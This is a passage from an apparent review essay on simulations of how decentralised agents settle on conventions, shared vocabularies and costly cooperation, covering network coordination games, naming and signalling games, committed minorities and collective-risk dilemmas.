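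Copy-the-best did much worse. Some runs reached full agreement when agents had 15 neighbours each, but others froze in disagreement even with 60. The simplest example is a pair of agents who have only each other as neighbours and choose differently. Both earn nothing, so neither sees anyone richer to copy, and they never agree. Under best response, the first to revise would match the other. Similarly, in larger networks, an agent playing A may have three neighbours on A and five on B, but it stays with A if its highest-earning neighbour plays A.

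Larger populations made agreement harder under copy-the-best but not under the other two rules. Raducha and San Miguel simulated up to 16,000 agents using copy-the-best. On one of the two curves they fitted to the results, a population ten times as large needs about a quarter more neighbours per agent before agreement starts to appear.

The results changed when A was the better convention and B the safer one. Proportional imitation and best response then led to B, whatever the connectivity or population size. Copy-the-best could lead to A, but only below a critical connectivity.

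| Rule | Agreement when the options are equal | Outcome when A is better and B safer |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | From 4 neighbours | B |
| Best response | From 4 neighbours, with some failures up to 11 | B |
| Copy-the-best | In some runs from 15 neighbours, with failures even at 60 | A with few neighbours, B with many |

The critical connectivity depends on the payoffs. In one set of games, two agents who both choose A earn 2 each, and two who both choose B earn 1 each. If they choose differently, the one on B earns nothing and the one on A loses *b*. When *b* is greater than 1, B is the safer option, and copiers end up on it if everyone is linked to everyone. In sparser networks, they can still settle on A at larger values of *b*. Up to about 250 neighbours, the highest value of *b* + 1 at which they settle on A falls by about 11% each time the connectivity doubles.

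Copiers therefore must have many neighbours to settle on one of two equal options, but few to choose a better option over a safer one. These requirements conflict less than they seem to, because a difference in payoffs helps copiers reach agreement. With eight neighbours each, copiers usually got stuck without agreeing when the options were equal, but agreed in most games with unequal options.

### Why few neighbours help copiers

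Copiers imitate the most successful agent they can see, and small neighbourhoods produce more extreme successes. Suppose 1,000 agents with eight neighbours each play the coordination game, and half of them start on each option. An agent on A earns 1 from each neighbour on A and 0 from each neighbour on B, while an agent on B earns 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The average agent earns 4 on A and 4.8 on B. But about 14% of the agents on A have at least six neighbours on A by chance and earn 6 or more, while no agent on B can earn more than 5.6.

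About 70 agents are therefore at the centre of a chance cluster of A players. If one of their neighbours is playing B and revises its choice at this point, it switches to A, because the highest earner it can see must be playing A. Each switch makes A more attractive to others nearby.

Large neighbourhoods even out these differences. With 250 neighbours each, an average agent on B earns 150, and an agent on A needs at least 151 neighbours on A to beat that. Fewer than one in 1,000 agents on A would start with that many. If every agent is linked to every other, all agents on A earn practically the same and there are no clusters to copy.

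The same clusters make little difference under the other two rules. Agents using best response ignore other agents' success, and agents using proportional imitation look at only one neighbour, who is rarely an exceptional earner.

### How much agents interact and how far they see

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues studied copy-the-best in much more detail, using the same payoffs in 1,118,149 runs on rings of 20 to 60 agents. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds, with randomly drawn values for how many partners agents had, how likely they were to meet each partner in a given round, how far they could see, and how often they made mistakes. The researchers then measured how much of the time agents spent in full agreement was spent agreeing on A.

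More interaction made A less likely, whether agents had more partners or met the same partners more often. Chance again explains much of this. In an evenly split population, an agent playing A who meets one partner has a 50% chance of earning 1, more than any agent playing B can earn. With 20 partners, its chance of averaging more than 0.7 is only about 2%.

Wider observation generally made A more likely. When agents could see further than the partners they played with, A accounted for 74.7% of the time in agreement, against 39.0% when they could not. The figure rose to 99.2% if the ring was also large compared with each agent's neighbourhood, which for a ring of 60 means at most three partners on each side. Seeing well beyond one's partners brought no clear gain over seeing slightly beyond them.

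These conditions are plausible for some choices but not others. A farmer may exchange seed with a few neighbours and see the harvests of many more. Conditions are less favourable to the better option when people choose a messaging app, because they interact with a large share of the people whose choices they can observe.

The two teams describe a 2006 theorem about rings, by Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, in opposite ways. Raducha and San Miguel write that having more neighbours favours A in that theorem, and they present their own random networks as the reverse case. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues write that a larger neighbourhood favours B. Raducha and San Miguel are right about the theorem itself, in which copiers on a large ring need more than the two adjacent partners to end up on A.

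The other description fits rings that are too small for the theorem to apply, where each agent's partners make up much of the population. Only about 11% of the simulation runs met the condition that the ring be large compared with the neighbourhood.

The contrast between rings and random networks is therefore smaller than Raducha and San Miguel suggest, since very high connectivity favours B on both. The networks differ at low connectivity, where copiers with two neighbours each on a ring settle on B in the long run, but copiers on very sparse random networks either agreed on A or didn't agree at all.

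### Belonging to two networks

People usually belong to several networks, such as a workplace and a neighbourhood, and may behave the same way in each. In *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks*, Raducha and San Miguel (2022) simulated two networks with some shared members, who had to choose the same convention, A or B, in both. A was the better convention in both networks. It was also safer in the first, but B was safer in the second to the same degree.

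Without shared members, the first network settled on A and the second on B. Under best response, the networks stayed divided until at least half of the members were shared, or a larger share if the two games differed strongly. With 40% shared, about 80% of the first network and 20% of the second played A. Once the overlap was large enough for the networks to agree, they settled on A as often as on B.

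Proportional imitation favoured A. In many of the settings, both networks always agreed on A within a certain range of overlap, although the same rule always leads to B, the safer option, on a single network. With still more overlap, some runs ended on B, so too much contact between the groups could be worse than a moderate amount.

Copy-the-best brought the networks into agreement even when they shared hardly any members, and in some games they always agreed on A. But Raducha and San Miguel tested this rule only where everyone in a network was linked to everyone else, so the result may not hold when people have few neighbours. A was also the safer option in one of the networks, an advantage it often lacks, so the simulations don't show that overlapping groups would adopt A if B were safer for all of them.

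*Network coevolution drives segregation and enhances Pareto optimal equilibrium selection* (Gonzalez Casado, Sanchez and San Miguel, 2023) describes a model in which agents could cut some of their links and form others while they played. The better convention won more often, but the population also tended to split into separate groups. Letting links change can therefore improve results on the second test, agreeing on the better option, while worsening them on the first, agreeing at all.

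### When agents should do different things

Some problems require people to make different choices. If one household on a street buys a snow blower and clears the pavement for its neighbours, the neighbours don't need to buy one. *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez, 2014) simulates this situation with the best-shot game. An agent receives 1 if it or at least one of its neighbours contributes, but contributing reduces its payoff, by 0.5 in the simulations. Half of the agents contributed at the start, and a tenth of them revised their choice in each round.

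Under proportional imitation, contributions disappeared. A contributor earns 0.5, while any neighbour who doesn't contribute earns 1 thanks to that contributor. Contributors therefore copy non-contributors, never the reverse. The simulated share of contributors after *t* rounds closely matched 1/(1 + e^(0.05*t*)), which is 27% after 20 rounds and less than 1% after 100. In the end everyone earns nothing, although any agent could earn 0.5 by contributing.

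Best response led to stable mixtures of contributors and non-contributors, because an agent contributes only if none of its neighbours does. If agents have *m* neighbours on average and a share *ρ* of the population contributes, the chance of having no contributing neighbour is about e^(−*mρ*). In a stable mixture this chance must equal *ρ*, which is about 17% when agents have ten neighbours on average. The simulations came close to such predictions. Agents with few neighbours did most of the contributing, because they were less likely to have a neighbour who contributed.

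Imitation still fails in this game when agents make mistakes. Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, calculated that contributions still vanish if agents only occasionally make the mistake of copying a neighbour who earns less. If they do so with a probability greater than the cost of contributing, everyone ends up contributing, which is wasteful because one contributor per neighbourhood is enough.

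Imitation worked well when Cimini and colleagues had the same kind of agents play a coordination game. On random networks where most agents had a similar number of neighbours, the population reached full agreement. Networks with a few highly connected agents (hubs) especially favoured the better option. That option had a fixed cost and a benefit that grew with the number of neighbours who had adopted it, so it became worthwhile for hubs first and spread from them. Imitation therefore failed in the best-shot game because copying does not suit a task that requires variety.

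Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, had all agents learn by best response and varied the task. In some populations agents gained by matching their neighbours, and in others by differing from them. Most networks had 30 agents with four neighbours on average. The researchers counted the stable states, in which no agent would gain by changing, and measured how many changes it took to reach one.

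The number of stable states varied enormously. When 50 agents on a line want to match and the threshold is not one half, there are only two stable states: everyone chooses A or everyone chooses B. If the agents want to differ, the same line can have more than 1.2 million. Hubs can preserve disagreement among agents who want to match. If eight hubs in a row each have at least five followers with no other neighbours, each hub and its followers can settle on either option independently, which allows 256 stable states for 50 agents.

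Many outcomes are possible, but not all are likely. From random starting points, the most common outcome among agents who wanted to match was that all of them ended up on the option with the lower threshold. On networks where the average path between two agents was long, these agents needed more changes to settle, while agents who wanted to differ needed fewer. Agreement was also generally more robust, since adding one random link to a settled network usually caused fewer changes among agents who wanted to match than among those who wanted to differ.

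### Responding to the whole population

In all these models, agents learn from their neighbours' behaviour or earnings. In Milburn and Ringsmuth's model, however, agents can't see or communicate with one another and have no payoffs to maximise. They respond only to a shared signal that is related to population size but contains random noise, as microbes might react to a substance they all release into their surroundings.

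In the simplest version, newcomers join a population at a constant base rate, adjusted up or down by the signal. The population grows exponentially on average if a stronger signal attracts newcomers, but its average size levels off if a stronger signal deters them. Nobody controls this process, but it isn't local learning, because the signal reflects the whole population, as Hayek's prices do.

In individual runs, the agents' best estimate of the population drifts gradually when the signal is noisy and jumps suddenly when it is clear. Milburn and Ringsmuth suggest that carbon prices, taxes and standards are signals of this kind, and that their success depends less on whether they fully price the damage from emissions than on how reliably they convey the state of the climate and society.

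Their model gives this suggestion only limited support. Reducing only the noise leaves average growth unchanged, and the modellers decide in advance whether a stronger signal attracts or repels agents. In the simplest version, no convention is better than another. The model shows that a population can respond collectively without contact between its members, but not that the response will be good.

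### What the modeller decides

A simulation can disprove a general claim. Raducha and San Miguel's simulations show that local learners don't always choose the safer option, and that the better option doesn't always win. Predicting what a real population will do is harder, because the simulated outcome depends on the learning rule the modeller chose. Raducha and San Miguel call for experiments to identify the rules people use, and researchers have tried to do this in the laboratory.

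Models that use the same update rule can still produce different results. Raducha and San Miguel found that connectivity did not affect which convention agents settled on under best response. Buskens and Snijders, who simulated the same rule on very small networks, found that having more neighbours could make the better convention more likely. Raducha and San Miguel let all agents play once before anyone revised their choice, and they warn that starting everyone with a payoff of zero instead can also change the results considerably.

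Other details had little effect. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues varied how agents break ties between equally successful options and whether they all revise at once, the share of time on A stayed between 55.8% and 55.9%.

The starting point matters much more. In the same simulations, 74.0% of the time agents spent in agreement was on A if most of them started on A, and 37.1% if most started on B, even after 200,000 rounds with mistakes. Raducha and San Miguel's agents started about evenly split, which also helps to explain why they settled quickly. With unequal options, agents using best response typically settled in about ten rounds, and those using proportional imitation took up to about 70, where a round gives each agent one chance to revise on average.

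Those times don't apply to a population that starts with everyone on B, because without mistakes everyone stays on B under all three rules. Many changes needed to cut emissions start much closer to that position than to an even split, because the old technology is already in use almost everywhere.

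## Models of a shared vocabulary forming without a designer

Language is the most favourable case for local learning, because speakers and listeners both gain from understanding each other and almost any sound will do as the word for "dog" if everyone uses it. If local learners struggled to agree on words, there would be little reason to expect them to agree on anything harder.

### How a signal acquires a meaning

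The philosopher David Lewis devised a game to explain how signals get their meanings. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès describe it in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011). A sender sees something and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act fits what the sender saw. The signals mean nothing at the start.

Suppose a lookout sees ships heading equally often for a north and a south harbour, and can raise a red or a blue flag. A porter sees the flag and walks to one of the harbours, and both get paid if the ship docks there. The lookout has four ways of matching flags to harbours and the porter has four ways of responding, which makes 16 combinations. Two always work, because both people use red for north and blue for south, or both use the reverse. Two always fail, and the remaining 12 work half the time.

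*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which the players of this game draw balls from urns. The lookout has an urn for each harbour, containing one red and one blue ball. The porter has an urn for each flag, containing one ball marked "north" and one marked "south". Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

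In the first round, a ship heads north, the lookout draws red and the porter draws "north". The lookout's urn for the north harbour now holds two red balls and one blue, and the porter's urn for the red flag holds two "north" balls and one "south". The chance of success rises from 50% to 61% if the next ship heads north, but falls to 42% if it heads south, because the lookout may still raise the red flag and the porter is now more likely to answer red with "north". If the next ship heads south and the players succeed with the blue flag, the chance of success becomes 56% for both harbours.

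The players can also reinforce a wrong choice by chance. If they had succeeded with the red flag for the southbound ship, red would have become the more likely flag for both harbours, and their chance of success would have returned to 50%. Argiento and colleagues proved that players recover from such false starts in the game with two equally likely states. In the long run they reach one of the two perfect codes, and which one depends on chance.

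### Codes that work only in part

The guarantee no longer holds when there are more things to signal. With a third harbour, east, and a third flag, green, the players may come to use red for both north and south, and either blue or green for east. The porter then always meets the eastbound ships but has to guess when the flag is red, so the code works two-thirds of the time. Neither player can easily repair it. If the lookout tries green for a southbound ship, the porter goes east and neither is rewarded, so the lookout adds no ball for that choice.

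Hu and colleagues proved that players can end up with such a flawed code even when all states are equally likely. One of their examples achieves 80% of the best possible success rate. They also proved that the expected success rate never falls on average from one round to the next and eventually settles, possibly below the maximum. The theorem shows that each of these flawed codes has some chance of emerging, but not how large that chance is.

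Even with two states, a useful code may fail to form if one state is much more common than the other. If 90% of ships head north, a porter who ignores the flags and always goes north is right 90% of the time. The lookout then gains nothing by using different flags, and the porter gains nothing by watching them. Simon Huttegger (2007) and Christina Pawlowitsch (2008) showed that whole populations can also settle on codes in which one signal covers several meanings.

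### The naming game

Real speakers can invent new words, which the signalling game's fixed set of signals doesn't allow. In 1995, the computer scientist Luc Steels proposed a model of how a population settles on one of these new words. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains that each agent first builds a private vocabulary at random, then aligns it with other agents' vocabularies through conversation. In early computer experiments described in Telepolis' *Interacting robot agents*, agents recorded how often each word had succeeded and preferred the most successful one. The more agents used a word, the more successful it became, so they used it even more.

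Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, found that agents can agree without keeping such records. Their version, usually called the minimal naming game, starts with agents who have no word for an object. It repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a word at random from its list and says it. If the list is empty, the speaker invents a word and stores it.
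3. If the hearer knows the word, the conversation succeeds, and both agents delete every other word from their lists.
4. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the conversation fails, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

A game with four agents might go like this:

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to Ben | bova (new) | Failure | bova | bova | – | – |
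| 2 | Cleo to Dan | tiki (new) | Failure | bova | bova | tiki | tiki |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | bova | Failure | bova | bova | tiki, bova | tiki |
| 4 | Cleo to Dan | bova | Failure | bova | bova | tiki, bova | tiki, bova |
| 5 | Ana to Dan | bova | Success | bova | bova | tiki, bova | bova |
| 6 | Dan to Cleo | bova | Success | bova | bova | bova | bova |

"Bova" won by luck. If Cleo had picked "tiki" in round 4, the conversation would have succeeded, she would have deleted "bova", and the group would have been evenly split again.

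A short proof shows that the agents always reach agreement eventually. Whatever words the agents currently know, one of them could speak twice to each of the others, using the same word every time. The first conversation ensures that the hearer knows the word, and the second makes the hearer delete all other words. This sequence is very unlikely in a large population, but its probability is never zero, so agreement must come at some point. The proof gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

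### How agreement slows as a population grows

When any agent can meet any other, a population of *N* agents invents about *N*/2 words for the same object. Most early conversations fail, so the agents' word lists grow. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) estimates how long the lists get. If each agent knows *k* words, the hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2*k*/*N*. A failure adds one word to the population's total, and a success removes about 2*k*. The total stops growing when gains and losses balance, at 2*k* × 2*k*/*N* of about 1, so *k* is then about half the square root of *N*. By this rough estimate, agents in a population of 10,000 each know about 50 words at the peak.

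After that, one word takes over quite suddenly. The total number of conversations needed for agreement grows as *N*^1.5, but the final transition takes up a smaller share of that total in larger populations. An observer could therefore see very little agreement until shortly before it became complete.

The type of network affects both the time and the memory that agents need. The table compares networks using growth rates from *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017). These rates alone don't show which network is fastest at a given size.

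| Who can talk to whom | Total conversations needed | Increase in conversations per agent if the population grows 100-fold | Longest word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | *N*^1.5 | 10-fold | Grow with the square root of *N* |
| Neighbours on a ring | *N*³ | 10,000-fold | Do not grow with *N* |
| Neighbours on a square grid | *N*² | 100-fold | Do not grow with *N* |
| Mostly neighbours, with some long-distance links | About *N*^1.4 | About 6-fold | Do not grow with *N* |

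On a ring, neighbours soon form clusters that share a word. But neither word has an advantage at the border between two clusters, so the border moves at random and takes about 100 times as long to travel ten times as far. The safer convention spread steadily around Ellison's ring because players at every border did better by using it.

Long-distance links solve this problem. Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks*, started with a ring and redirected a small share of its links to random agents. The new links at first slowed the growth of clusters, because borders between clusters tended to get stuck near them, but they made full agreement much faster. Montanari and Saberi found that long-distance links slow the spread of innovations that players adopt only once enough of their neighbours have. In the naming game, by contrast, an agent can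 learn a word from one conversation and can know the old and new words at the same time.

### Communities that keep their own words

Tight communities in real social networks can keep rival words in use. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, simulated the game on friendship networks from American schools. They ran it 10,000 times on one network of 1,127 students with about nine friends each, with each agent speaking an average of 10,000 times per run. One word remained in 10% of the runs, two in 35% and three in 55%. Agents did reach agreement on an artificial network that had the same number of students, friends per student and triangles of friends, but no separate communities.

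The groups that kept their own words were largely divided by school and race. In one run, black and white students formed separate groups in both the high school and the middle school, until the two middle-school groups merged. In theory, a lucky enough series of conversations would eventually end such divisions, but in practice that may never happen.

In another version of the game that Baronchelli describes, agents who have had a successful conversation delete their other words only with a certain probability. Below a critical value of that probability, at least two words survive indefinitely, even if everyone can talk to everyone. Agreement in the basic game therefore depends partly on how readily agents give up words that have worked before.

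### Replacing a word that everyone uses

Once everyone in a population uses the same word, that word will not change by itself, because every conversation succeeds. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, examined whether a committed minority could replace the shared word. They assumed that any agent can meet any other, and that all agents start with the same word except for a minority who always use another.

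The minority needs to make up about 9.8% of the population. Below that share, other agents often learn the new word but drop it again after a successful conversation with the old one. Random fluctuations would eventually lead everyone to adopt the new word, but the waiting time grows exponentially with the population, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million agents need about twice as long as a thousand. Just below the threshold, about 65% of the population still knows only the old word, so a campaign can be close to succeeding while most agents have yet to learn the new one.

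The threshold depends on who the committed agents are. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) let some agents communicate more than others. A minority of very active communicators needed about a tenth as many members as a randomly selected minority to convert the rest. Divisions between partisan communities made conversion harder.

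The result has attracted attention outside linguistics. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) cites models with such a threshold and includes a committed minority in a combined model of society and climate. Xie and colleagues mention that the American civil rights movement started shortly after black Americans passed 10% of the population. This is weak support for the threshold, because a group's share of the population is a poor measure of how many people are committed to a cause.

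The 10% figure also applies only to changes that cost little. Xie and colleagues recommend other models for innovations that require an investment, which would include replacing a gas boiler or a coal plant. The threshold is the same whichever word the minority prefers, so a committed minority could replace a clearer word with a less clear one.

### Passing a language on to new learners

In the models described so far, the same agents talk to each other throughout. In the iterated learning models that the linguist Simon Kirby developed around 2000, each generation of agents learns its language from examples produced by the previous one. The learners hear names for only some of the things they must later talk about, and this limit can cause the language to develop structure.

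Suppose a language has names for 25 objects, each with one of five colours and one of five shapes. If the names are unrelated, a learner who hears 10 of them has to make up the other 15, and the old ones are lost. If each name combines a colour word with a shape word, the learner has a 94% chance of hearing "red" and can reuse it for red objects whose names they haven't heard. Combinable names therefore survive from one generation to the next more often than unrelated ones, and any regular pattern that arises by chance tends to spread.

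Nobody in these models plans the structure, yet the language becomes easier to learn and can describe new things. But the learners must already be able to notice and reuse parts of names. Ease of learning alone does not make a language useful, since the easiest language to learn has one word for everything. The improvement also takes many generations, which matters little for grammar but would be far too slow in an epidemic.

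### Common ground online and offline

People who want to act together need shared words, and each must know that the others understand those words. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates how such mutual knowledge forms. Its 500 agents can choose among several rival expressions, such as slang terms. For each expression, an agent has a level of certainty between −1 and 1 that others know it.

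Senders tend to choose expressions they think others know, and receivers are more likely to accept an expression if they think others know it. Suppose a sender's certainty about an expression is 0.5. In the simulations, it rises to 0.6 if the receiver accepts the expression and falls to 0.2 if the receiver rejects it. If the receiver doesn't reply, it falls to 0.4 when the sender takes the silence as neutral and to 0.2 when the sender takes it as rejection.

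Ye and colleagues model face-to-face conversation by losing 10% of replies and having senders treat silence as rejection. In their model of online conversation, half of the replies are lost and senders treat silence as neutral. With up to eight expressions, the face-to-face agents typically ended up with a single common ground. With 16, they formed two groups on average, while the online agents formed about 12. When senders treated silence as acceptance and had many expressions to choose from, common ground could collapse, leaving over 30% of agents in no group.

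Agreement was most reliable when half the replies were lost and senders took silence as rejection, because the imagined rejections quickly eliminated most of the expressions. Ye and colleagues suggest that platforms or social norms could encourage people to treat silence as rejection, which might help populations coordinate on climate change or pandemics.

The simulations don't show that this would be an improvement. All the expressions in the model are equally good, so nothing is lost when most of them disappear. If one were an accurate warning about a new virus and the others were rumours, the same process could eliminate the warning. The two settings are also assumptions about online and offline conversation, not measurements.

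### How far the analogy with global problems goes

Agents in naming games are assumed to share an interest in communicating successfully. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research*, note that research on these games rarely addresses why agents communicate in the first place. Someone who invents their own word for "dog" gains nothing, because nobody understands it, but a country that keeps burning cheap coal while others cut their emissions does gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

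Agents in the naming game also find out immediately whether each conversation has worked. Baronchelli reports that the time to agreement grows with population size in the same way if only the hearer updates its list after a success, so the speaker can do without this information. But the hearer still has to know which object the speaker meant. People who drive to work get no comparable feedback about their effect on the atmosphere, and people who pass on a virus may never find out that they did.

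Slow agreement does little harm in language. Americans, for example, have long said both "soda" and "pop". But in an epidemic, a population that is certain to agree on precautions eventually may still agree too late.

The naming game can't show whether a population chooses well, because all its words are equally good. In the signalling game, which can show this, players sometimes settle on a code that works only two-thirds of the time. The models apply most directly to parts of global problems that resemble language, such as finding a greeting to replace the handshake or a common meaning for "carbon-neutral". Even then, everyone could adopt a meaning of "carbon-neutral" that leaves out most of a product's emissions.

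## Models of cooperation that costs the cooperator

Unlike a speaker who adopts the common word, a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gives up a payoff *c* in every encounter, so copying works against cooperation.

If a share *x* of the population cooperates and everyone meets everyone, each player receives *bx* on average. Defectors keep the full amount, while cooperators keep *bx* − *c*. Defectors therefore earn *c* more at any value of *x*, so players who copy higher earners switch from cooperation to defection and never back. Under proportional imitation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by the same factor in every period. If it halves each time, it falls from 99:1 to 1:99 in a little over 13 periods. Everyone ends up with almost nothing, although each switch raised the earnings of the player who made it. A larger benefit *b* does not help, because cooperators and defectors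 receive it equally.

### Clusters of cooperators

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed one way cooperation can survive when it puts the cooperator at a disadvantage in *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992). Each player on a square grid played only with its immediate neighbours, then copied the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood.

A small example shows why this helps. Let *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, give each player four neighbours, and have all players revise at the same time. A single defector among cooperators earns 20, 5 from each neighbour. The cooperators next to it earn 11 and those further away earn 16, so the defector's four neighbours copy it. The five defectors now reduce one another's earnings. The one in the middle gets nothing and the other four get 15 each. Every cooperator beside them has a cooperating neighbour who earns 16, more than any defector earns, so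 nobody else switches and defection stops at five players.

Cooperators can also spread. In a square block of four cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator earns 6 and each defector along the block's edge earns 5, so those defectors switch to cooperating. A lone cooperator, however, earns −4 and immediately copies a defecting neighbour.

In Nowak and May's simulations with eight neighbours, cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in constantly shifting patterns, with cooperators making up about 32% of the population. The result depends on when players revise their strategies. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed in 1993 that cooperation died out in one of these cases if players revised one at a time. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied that, for other payoffs, cooperation survived when players revised this way.

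### A limit on the number of neighbours

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) derived a condition for networks in which every player has *k* neighbours. Natural selection favours cooperation if *b*/*c* is greater than *k*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the cooperator.

In a farming example, when a tenant dies, the new tenant copies the methods of a neighbouring farm, and is more likely to choose a successful one. Biologists call this death-birth updating. Because methods spread only between neighbours, similar farms end up next to each other. In a large population, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than a defector has. That extra cooperator provides a benefit of *b*, while cooperating with all *k* neighbours costs *kc*, so cooperators do better on average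 if *b* is greater than *kc*.

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, a cooperator gains 5 from the extra cooperator and loses 1 for each neighbour it has. Selection therefore favours cooperation when it has four neighbours and loses 4, but defection when it has ten and loses 10.

Selection "favours" cooperation here if a single cooperator's descendants or imitators are more likely to take over the population than they would be if behaviour made no difference to success. In a population of 1,000, that means a chance higher than one in 1,000, and it may be only slightly higher. The rule also assumes a large population and weak selection, meaning that payoffs from the game have only a small effect on who is copied. In a population of *N*, the exact threshold is (*N* − 2)/(*N*/*k* − 2). With four neighbours each, that is close to 4 for 1,000 players but 6 for 20 players, so a benefit of five times the cost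 would be enough in the larger population but not in the smaller one.

The order in which players are replaced matters most. Ohtsuki and Nowak compared death-birth updating with two alternatives. Under birth-death updating, a successful player is chosen first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under imitation, a player reconsiders its behaviour, taking into account its own success as well as its neighbours'. They also showed that comparing oneself with a single neighbour has the same effect as birth-death updating.

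| How behaviour changes | Condition for cooperation | *b* = 5, *c* = 1, four neighbours | *b* = 5, *c* = 1, ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer copies one of the neighbours (death-birth) | *b*/*c* > *k* | Favoured | Not favoured |
| A player weighs its own success against all its neighbours' (imitation) | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 | Not favoured | Not favoured |
| A player compares itself with one neighbour, or a successful player displaces one (birth-death) | None | Not favoured | Not favoured |

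The benefit of neighbourhoods disappears in the last row because the two players being compared are neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector receives *b* from the cooperator it is competing with. These benefits cancel out, leaving only the cost *kc*. Proportional imitation, the form of copying that theorists use most often, is a rule of this kind, so a regular network does not help cooperation under it when selection is weak.

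Real networks are less regular, and some of the differences help cooperation. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, extended the analysis to ties of unequal strength. The result then depends on an effective number of neighbours, which can be well below ten for people who have ten contacts but deal mostly with three. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* cites simulations in which highly connected players greatly improved cooperators' survival when payoffs strongly affected copying. In the paper's own model, players could also replace their ties to defectors, and cooperation took over if they did so quickly enough relative to how often they changed their behaviour.

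None of these results carries over easily to climate change. Clusters protect cooperators because the benefits they create stay mostly within the cluster, but emission cuts benefit every country. In effect, all countries are neighbours, and the exact condition cannot be met in such a population, however large the benefit.

### A game in which neighbourhoods do harm

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004) that local interaction does not always help cooperation. Many researchers had assumed that it did for about a decade after Nowak and May's paper.

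Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth *b* to each of them and costs *c* in total. If both shovel, they share the cost and each gains *b* − *c*/2. If only one shovels, that driver gains *b* − *c* and the other gains *b*. If neither shovels, neither gains anything. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver whose partner won't shovel is better off shovelling alone. The game is a two-player relative of the best-shot game, in which one snow blower is enough for a street.

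When everyone meets everyone, cooperators and defectors coexist, because each has the higher payoff when it is rare. Their payoffs are equal when the share of cooperators is (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*/2). With *b* = 5, that share is 89% if *c* = 1 and 33% if *c* = 4.

In the snowdrift game, Hauert and Doebeli usually found fewer cooperators on a grid than in a well-mixed population, and none when the cost was high relative to the benefit. Players in this game do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin branches with defectors along both sides rather than compact blocks.

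### A target and a shared risk

Models of climate action usually have a different structure, because a small cut in emissions by one country achieves little unless enough others do the same. In the collective-risk dilemma, a group must reach a contribution target or each member probably loses what they kept. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* describes it as a widely used model of whether the world can cut its emissions. Members who contribute risk both that others will free-ride and that the group will miss the target anyway.

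Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, modeled players who learn a game by copying those who earn more. Each of the *N* players in a group starts with the same stake, and a cooperator contributes a fraction *c* of it. If at least *M* players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it with probability *r*, the risk.

A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly *M* − 1 of the other players contribute. With fewer, the group fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. Contributing therefore pays if

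*r* × (chance of being decisive) > *c*.

If each of the others contributes with probability *x*, a player's chance of being decisive is the binomial probability C(*N* − 1, *M* − 1) *x*^(*M*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*N*−*M*). Players don't have to calculate this, because when the condition holds, contributors earn more on average than non-contributors, so copying spreads contribution.

Suppose the risk of losing the stake if the group falls short is 0.9, contributing costs 0.1 of the stake, and each of the others contributes with probability one half. In a group of six that needs three contributors, a member's contribution is decisive if exactly two of the other five contribute, which has a probability of 10/32, or about 31%. Contributing therefore saves 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.28 of the stake on average, for a cost of 0.1. In a group of 100 that needs 50, the chance of being decisive is about 8%, so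 contributing saves about 0.07 of the stake, less than it costs.

| Group size | Contributors needed | Chance of being decisive | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 31% | 0.28 | +0.18 |
| 20 | 10 | 18% | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| 50 | 25 | 11% | 0.10 | About 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 8% | 0.07 | −0.03 |

As players copy one another, the share who contribute changes, and so does the chance that one player's contribution is decisive. In the group of six, a player does better by contributing only if between about 13% and 72% of the population contributes. Below 13%, too few others contribute for one more to make a difference, and cooperation dies out. From any higher starting point, the population moves to 72%. At that level, about 95% of groups reach their target, although more than a quarter of players free-ride.

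A more demanding target makes cooperation harder to start but more widespread once it does. If five of the six players must contribute, cooperation grows only once it has reached about 45%, but it then rises to about 98%.

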